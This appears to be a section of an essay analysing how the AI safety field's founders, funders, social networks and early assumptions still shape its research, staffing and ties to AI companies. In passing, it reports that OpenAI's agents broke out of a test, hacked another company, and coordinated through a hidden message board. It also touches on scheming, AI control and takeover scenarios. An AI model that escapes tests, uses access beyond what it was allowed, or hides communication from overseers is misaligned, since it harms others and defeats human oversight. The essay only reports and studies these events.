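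Muehlhauser's own cases show that a movement can succeed without serving the interests of the rich. American environmentalists won a series of strong laws in the 1960s and 1970s, even though these laws often obstructed big business. The movement depended much more on small donors and local groups, and about 20 million people reportedly took part in the first Earth Day in 1970. AI safety instead grew with support from a few large donors and reached a mass audience only after chatbots became common.

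Today's AI companies profit from the technology and also employ many of the people who study its dangers. None of the four fringe fields began with backers in that position. The danger from asteroids did not come from anything a company sold. Missile-defence scientists stood to gain from fear of asteroids, but they did not make the danger worse by studying it. The first bioethics centres relied mainly on money from foundations and the government, though hospitals later gave bioethicists a place on their committees.

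Safety researchers at an AI company can study its newest models before outsiders can, and the company can change a model when they find a fault. The cryonicists and Drexler's followers had no comparable access to the laboratories of the scientists who rejected them. But an AI company also decides whether its safety research continues and what its staff may publish.

A closer precedent is the American conservative legal movement, which Muehlhauser describes using a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Its first public-interest law firms relied on local businessmen, who generally dropped their free-market principles when government intervention favoured their own businesses. In 1980 a report for one of the movement's donors, the Scaife Foundation, recommended relying less on business. Several foundations changed their strategy as a result, and a second generation of law firms won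 important cases before the Supreme Court.

Employees of AI companies have kept some independence from their employers. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal for ways to slow research that those companies were racing to automate.

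## Do the founders' networks still shape who works in the field and who pays?

The founders of AI safety met on mailing lists, lived mostly in California and Oxford, and relied on a few rich donors, starting with Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Critics say the founders still influence the field. But the field's current habits can resemble the founders' by coincidence, or because anyone who studied the same subject would pick them up.

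It is fair to call a trait an inherited bias if the founders had it, the field still has it, and the subject alone does not explain it. The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can restart the field with different people, though a neighbouring field sometimes offers a comparison.

### Recruits who read the same books

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues describe the field's core as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where its members work and meet, which Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists on a page about the research:

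- **Web forums and career advice**, through which newcomers find arguments, friends and jobs.
- **Forecasting**, in which members estimate when advanced AI will arrive, and so how urgent their work is.
- **Research papers**, many of which appear on forums without peer review.
- **Prize competitions**, in which donors pay for good answers to questions they have chosen.

In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed recalls that the group began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity. They noticed that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Recruits also tended to read the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises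 the study's main concern as "epistemic monoculture", in which close-knit people who rely on trust and reputation stop challenging each other.

The study began with grants from Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, so it was bound to find effective altruists. Ahmed and her colleagues also describe the field's members as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini), which leaves out many people who work on the ordinary failures of AI. The study is good evidence of how the core recruits, but not of how much of the field belongs to the core.

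Reliable figures on who works in AI safety are scarce. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, says that women are "few and far between", especially in technical jobs, but gives no percentage. It also describes a mostly male and nearly all-white crowd at a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March.

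The field's location is probably not an inherited bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is in London, so a new group that wanted to study the most advanced models would move to the same cities.

It is harder to tell whether the founders' networks explain the shortage of women. Most of the founders were men, and the subject does not put women off, since a 2025 poll cited by Transformer found them more than twice as concerned about AI as men. But the field recruits heavily from computer science and mathematics, where men also outnumber women, so it may have inherited the imbalance from those disciplines rather than from the extropians. If so, the choice of disciplines to recruit from is part of the problem. A field-builder who posts as guneyulasturker on a forum for effective altruists reports a common complaint that the field's training programmes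 focus too much on producing researchers.

Ties to effective altruism come closest to passing the test. The movement did not exist in the 1990s, so the first founders could not have had such ties, but some of its members discovered AI safety through blogs where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. A person can fear superintelligence without being an effective altruist. Transformer points out that effective altruists do only a small part of the world's work on global health and animal welfare, the movement's other main causes, but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up before almost anyone else.

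These ties extend into at least one AI company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were a tiny share of Anthropic's staff, though, and registering doesn't prove that someone belongs to the movement.

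The supply of recruits is also growing quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many of these applicants must have heard of the subject in the news or at university rather than from a friend of the founders. But MATS chooses which of them to admit, and most of its money comes from the same small circle of donors.

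### One large funder, and a second that collapsed

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient gave away about $1 billion that year across all its causes, so roughly four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

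Two lists on online forums give a rough idea of its share. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* has estimates for 2024, and *AI safety funder bulletin* has figures for 2025 and forecasts for 2026.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | All funders listed | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $63.6 million | $111.2 million | 57% |
| 2025 | $400 million | about $554 million | 72% |
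| 2026 (forecast) | $1 billion | about $1.78 billion | 56% |

The two lists count funding differently. The 2024 estimates include $10 million from an American government agency, while the later list leaves out governments and counts some money twice. This difference may explain part of the apparent jump in 2025. On both lists, one organisation supplied more than half the money.

The smaller funds are also less independent than they look. About half the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025, is a real alternative to Open Philanthropy, so a donor from the Singularity Summit years is still an important funder.

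For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February. By August it had awarded $18.7 million in AI safety grants to named recipients, or about $32 million by a broader estimate, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset published in July 2026. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that November. The fund closed, some recipients had to return money, and others may never have received what it had promised.

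Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people cannot trust, had received $6.6 million from FTX that July and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy the same year. A group that had relied on FTX alone was in much more trouble. The collapse therefore left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, its older donor. It also damaged the reputation of effective altruism.

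*A genealogy of AI safety* argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its figures for government programmes add up to about $339 million over all years, including about $159 million for the British institute and its predecessor. But its dataset lacks Coefficient's total for 2025, which the bulletin puts at $400 million. That one private funder apparently gave more in 2025 than all these governments had given in total. Government funding has made the field less dependent on private donors but has not replaced them.

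### Money made in AI

The next large donors will probably be people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the promise at $112 billion at the November share sale price, which is 16 times the $7 billion Coefficient has given to all causes. Much of the new money may go to global health or other causes, and many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026.

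If this wealth funded the groups that check AI companies, their budgets would depend on those companies' share prices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at the company. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, from a fortune made mainly at Facebook. If Anthropic and OpenAI shares pay for the next such grant, a fall in AI stocks could reduce the budget for investigations just when companies are tempted to cut their own safety work.

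More donors will not necessarily make funding decisions more independent, because most donors need advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient's AI team, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on a tiny number of advisers. It lists about 110 people who work on AI safety grants at the main funders, 70 of them at Coefficient.

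### Has dependence on a few funders narrowed the research?

Jack Lewars argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that if a group has only one possible major funder, its survival can depend on one official's opinion. The group therefore has a reason to guess what that official wants before proposing anything. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He runs an advisory firm for donors and acknowledges that he would benefit if they spread their money more widely.

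If each funder rejected half of all good but unusual proposals, a field with a single funder would leave half of them unfunded. If the field had five funders who judged independently, all five would reject only about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) of these proposals.

But more funders also make it more likely that somebody will back a harmful project. If five funders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Lewars answers this objection by saying that a handful of large funders could share their assessments. That would reduce the danger but make their judgements less independent. If all five hired from the same circle, they might also make much the same decisions as a single funder.

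Evidence that funding has narrowed the field is mostly anecdotal. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Both critics may be right, but they run organisations that compete for money or attention.

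*A genealogy of AI safety* found some evidence to the contrary. It counted only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, although the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Grants alone can hardly have caused that growth, but AI companies fund a good deal of interpretability research, so Hendrycks could still be right about Anthropic. The dataset also records 24 new organisations in 2024, many of them small and specialised.

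The decline of the mathematical theory that MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, had promoted is stronger evidence that the founders' friends did not simply pay for the founders' ideas. If they had, this research would have been the last to lose support. Instead, donors lost interest as large language models made experiments possible, and in 2024 MIRI turned from research to communications and policy.

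Coefficient Giving concedes part of the criticism. Before it changed its name, it wrote that it supplied a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which publishes sharp criticism of the field's insularity. This suggests that the foundation tolerates criticism, and also that its critics can have trouble finding other backers. A dominant funder would have its greatest effect on projects that nobody dared to propose, which do not appear in a list of grants.

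### Forums, preprints and closed meetings

The extropians agreed to keep their early discussions private, and Yudkowsky put his designs on the web without sending them to journals. Many alignment researchers still publish first on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his essays. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only once they have earned "significant trust" from existing members. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, having a professional job in alignment is not enough to be admitted.

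The article mainly argues that this system lets people move quickly but also lets their mistakes persist. Researchers find collaborators among friends, read work by people they know and can mistake agreement within the group for truth. The article quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with failed research on ape language fifty years ago. They warn that concerned people may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Luke Muehlhauser had found much the same fault in Yudkowsky's 2001 work.

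The field's defenders answer that universities left them little choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. In *aog's Shortform*, a LessWrong user adds that close intellectual circles are good at producing new ideas because members can build on assumptions that outsiders would keep questioning.

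Parts of this defence are convincing. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post preprints, papers that go online before referees approve them, so the founders deserve neither credit nor blame for that habit. AI safety also still had no conference of its own in 2021 and relied on workshops at larger ones, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

But academic hostility no longer explains much. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have plenty of students who want to study it. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Only the last reason concerns speed. Admitting people to a forum because existing members trust them,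 and writing mainly for acquaintances, therefore fit the test for an inherited bias fairly well.

Closed meetings are easier to justify. *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that people in the field feared public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. This fear had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI. But avoiding attention meant that few people outside their circle knew or trusted them when the public became alarmed.

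*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in the field about its mistakes, and their most common complaints included insularity and too much theory. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices as part of a new effort to reach the public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more formal remedy, requiring researchers to publish their materials so that strangers can check the results.

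### Influence on the companies, or capture by them?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people move between safety groups and AI developers, but individual cases are easy to find. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI developers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, most of what the foundation spent on AI safety that year.

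One view is that these ties give safety researchers influence. Somebody inside a company can test a model and persuade colleagues to delay its release. An outsider whom the staff already trust may get inside the company after an accident, as the investigators from Redwood and METR did. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the experts at such nonprofits could later work for regulators. He also said that his foundation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

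The opposite view is that the companies have captured the people who ought to restrain them. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. Another former employee said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

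These accounts can both be true, because a researcher may improve a product while losing the freedom to criticise the company. It would be evidence of influence if a company accepted a serious delay or cost at its safety staff's request, and evidence of capture if outside groups softened their findings or stopped proposing measures the companies disliked. The joint investigation at OpenAI does not look like a cover-up, since it reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. But a company that invites its own investigators can decide not to invite them again.

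The test for inheritance gives a mixed result here. The Singularity Institute hoped to build AI itself, and its Summit helped DeepMind find an investor, so the field has long been close to developers. Some of this closeness is unavoidable, just as computer security experts have to work with the firms whose software they examine. But the work doesn't require people who inspect AI companies to share friends and donors with them.

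Groups in the field differ on whether they accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published rule on donations from employees of those companies.

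Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside reviewers examine companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community, and that employees' donations could become a major source of income for the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviewing.

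## Do the founders' assumptions still shape what the field studies?

The founders passed on ideas as well as contacts. They disagreed about a lot, but many of them shared four assumptions. They pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a fixed goal, and expected it to become powerful suddenly. They thought the main danger was human extinction, and they looked for technical solutions before political ones.

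The most detailed count of what safety researchers now study comes from two of their critics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. The models classed 2,182 as AI safety, defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Their share of all the papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The table shows the three most common subjects, followed by four that bear on the early assumptions.

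| Main subject | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-seeking agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Governance, forecasting and AI welfare | 28 | 1.3% |
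| Systems of several AIs | 19 | 0.9% |

Conferences are only part of the field. AI companies publish reports on their own websites, many alignment researchers post on forums, and policy researchers have their own journals. A small number in the table therefore means that a subject is uncommon in ordinary AI research, though people may still work on it elsewhere.

### A single agent with a fixed goal

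In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine takes its one goal literally and treats everything else as raw material, turning the solar system into a calculator. MIRI later did much of its research on idealised mathematical agents, but by the 2020s this kind of theory made up less than 2 per cent of safety papers at the main conferences.

Researchers lost interest partly because language models behave differently. Alex Turner, one of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024, argued that these models have not turned out to be "literal genies", since a person can ask for a short program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Jamie Bernardi, another of the experts, pointed out that the models get their abilities from huge amounts of training data. If a model sought power, it might have picked up the habit from people instead of working out that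 power is useful.

Companies now try to guide such models with written principles. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions do not cover.

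Whoever gave Bostrom's machine its goal would have had to think of every exception in advance. OpenAI instead relies on a model to understand a principle and apply it to new cases. This is closer to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001, which also depended on the machine's character. But OpenAI keeps the final say over its models, while Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could overrule his machine.

The Model Spec shows how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they actually behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. A model might also understand the principles and not follow them. Three months before the revision, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

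Researchers have therefore mostly dropped the literal-minded maximiser, but they still worry about an agent that does something its makers did not intend. The weakest part of the founders' assumption now looks like the idea that there would be a single agent. OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other through a hidden message board, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the safety papers up to 2025 were mainly about systems of several AIs.

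### A sudden takeoff

In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a single program that would rewrite its own code at the "maximum potential speed". *AI 2027* instead describes a company using AI systems to do the research that people do at AI companies, with a takeoff that lasts about two years.

Four experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought a very fast AI takeoff was likely, and one thought it was unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal life to uncontrolled superhuman systems in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years. Both thought the critical moment would come when AI could do AI research.

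Daniel Filan gave a reason to expect slower change. If Google could hire an unlimited number of graduates, which is roughly what a human-level language model would provide, it would soon run out of people to supervise them, and somebody would still have to build phones and maintain servers. Max More had made a similar objection to Vinge in 1998.

The assumption survives in its newer form, and people at AI companies now hold it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were worried about automated AI research, a concern that does not require believing a program could become superintelligent overnight.

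### Extinction as the main stake

AI companies have written part of this assumption into their rules. Silva and Oduro point out that the companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards or stop, focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no such trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do.

By contrast, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from conferences were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Interest in catastrophe is probably greater than this count suggests, because a paper's subject does not reveal its author's motive. Evan Hubinger, for example, told the interviewer that interpretability was the only way to rule out deception by an AI, so concern about extinction might motivate a paper on the inner workings of a small model. Even so, researchers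 can do most of this work without having an opinion about extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk and found that many treated AI as an autonomous being, sometimes a conscious one. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. This goes further than the founders did, since Bostrom's calculator needs no feelings to be dangerous. But the reviewers searched for papers on existential risk, so their results are weak evidence about AI safety as a whole.

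People who take the danger seriously also disagree about what the disaster would be. Seven of the 17 experts largely accepted the story of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared something like a bank run, in which people stop trusting courts, banks and other institutions that use AI, and the economy collapses. Filan imagined machines running the world and leaving people in a wildlife reserve the size of Australia.

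All 17 already thought that AI might be an existential risk, and none came from MIRI, so the full range of opinion is even wider. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in what they expect to happen and why, and much less in their moral values.

### Technical solutions before political ones

Vinge dismissed the idea of a legal ban in 1993, and Yudkowsky's early plans relied on a small team getting the design right. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US suspected that many people in the field unconsciously wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments.

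This assumption has weakened the most. Seven of the experts wanted regulation, mostly compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model, while two said they were unenthusiastic. MIRI itself had turned to policy by 2024, and the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

The research has changed less than the campaigning. Few of the conference papers discuss governance, but political scientists have little reason to submit work to machine-learning conferences. The review by Bareis and colleagues is better evidence, because they searched databases covering every academic subject and still found few papers that considered politics, the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure, such as power stations, that an uncontrollable AI would need.

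### Has the field cut itself off from research on present harms?

AI ethics is the study of discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI does to people now. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far AI ethics has separated from AI safety. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

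Of the collaborations studied, 83.1 per cent stayed within either safety or ethics. The figures imply that for every collaboration between the two groups, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. If people had ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, about 50 per cent of collaborations would have stayed within one group, assuming the groups were roughly equal in size.

The gap is real, but some of the other results make it look smaller. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had published work that matched both lists of keywords. Roytburg and Miller warn that the connections between the groups depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking the two groups. But the figure was still about 53 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence has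 nothing to do with the divide. Ethics researchers were also slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in ethics. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each side, compared with 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, seem at first to contradict the idea of a split. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed AI safety papers found by November 2023 and concluded that the field mainly deals with practical problems in current systems. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that mislead a model. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included work on agents that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers on existential risk.

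The review's method favoured this result. Its search covered words beginning with "robust", which engineers apply to all sorts of software, and left out the forums where many alignment researchers publish. Still, it included only papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive, so it does show that a great deal of safety research has little to do with superintelligence.

Both studies can be right because one measured who works together and the other measured what papers are about. A researcher who teaches a program to recognise blurred photographs works on a present-day system but may never write a paper with someone who studies whether the program makes more mistakes with black women's faces. Silva and Oduro's figures support this explanation. About 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. About 1 per cent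 of safety papers included a study of people, while 94 per cent relied on automatic scores.

The main difference is that one side studies models and the other studies the people they affect. The founders' interest in the distant future only partly explains this difference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that both sides worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak oversight.

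### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, who studies discrimination by AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a harsher criticism in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, presents their argument that the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The argument has roughly four steps:

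1. The eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they ranked people by their supposed intelligence.
2. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving humanity but hoped to do it with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent British eugenicist, promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957.
3. The later movements took over the transhumanists' admiration for intelligence and came to hope for a superintelligence.
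4. Because they expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction, their members treat it as more important than the harm AI does to people today, and some of them race to build it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk is stronger evidence than the history of a word. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that the paper's definition treats a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress as a failure comparable to nuclear war. On this reading, the definition counts the failure of a transhumanist hope as a disaster. Bostrom's list of risks also included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity would slowly become less intelligent because less talented people had more children, though he expected new technology to make the question irrelevant first.

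Silva and Oduro apply the argument to race, claiming that AI safety leaves out racism because of its intellectual roots. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named black communities. Several studies found that filters for toxic language harm people who speak African American English. Such filters are a safety measure, but the researchers described the harm as an ethics problem.

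Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from how they set up their count, because they told the models to class most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore checked the wording separately, without relying on those categories, and found that only three of 254 abstracts focused on race described the harm in terms of safety.

It is less clear that the founders are to blame. Two of the safety papers, about one in 1,100, dealt substantially with race. At the four large machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, 30 of all 52,977 papers did, or about one in 1,800. If AI safety had inherited its neglect of race from the extropians, the neglect should be worse there than in machine learning generally, and it doesn't seem to be.

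One broader reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the mathematics of correlation partly to further eugenics, and scientists who detest eugenics use it every day. Likewise, whether people can control a machine cleverer than they are does not depend on who first asked the question. An idea's origin can still influence which problems people think are worth studying, and Gebru and Torres's argument is more convincing as an explanation of the field's priorities than as a reason to dismiss its warnings.

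The other reply is that many researchers came to the subject by other routes. Good's interest went back to his talks with Turing, and Bart Selman and Thomas Dietterich came from AI research. Globaia, in a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, concedes that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to these movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It covers both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who expect opposite things from superintelligence, so it doesn't help much in predicting what a person will do.

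### What outsiders could see

The founders' distance from respectable science may also have helped them. AI researchers in the 1990s had careers to consider, and members of the 2009 panel had reason to fear that public alarm would hurt their research. Yudkowsky and the other extropians had no laboratory to protect and no AI colleagues whose respect they could lose.

Adam Gleave, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought the field's value lay in noticing problems others miss because the evidence "isn't staring them in the face". Hubinger defended MIRI's much-criticised theory on similar grounds. When its researchers did that work, nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so they could either theorise or wait. By the time of the interview, he thought all the best work was experimental.

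Some evidence suggests that experts who dismiss the danger have not looked at it closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. But their lack of worry could explain why they knew less, since a person who finds the danger silly has little reason to read about it.

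Outsiders are not always right. The cryonicists and Drexler's followers also saw things that established scientists preferred to ignore, and so far they have achieved much less. Nor did the founders necessarily know what to do about the danger they had spotted. People worried about AI helped to start OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but five of the experts thought the world would probably be better off without these companies. Gleave said that the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

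The case for outsiders also applies to people the safety community has tended to ignore. Researchers who study discrimination by AI have often found faults that companies had commercial reasons to overlook. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Two of the experts criticised their own field for dismissing such work too quickly. Gleave pointed out that safety researchers and those who study discrimination both want independent audits, and that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is good practice for aligning it.
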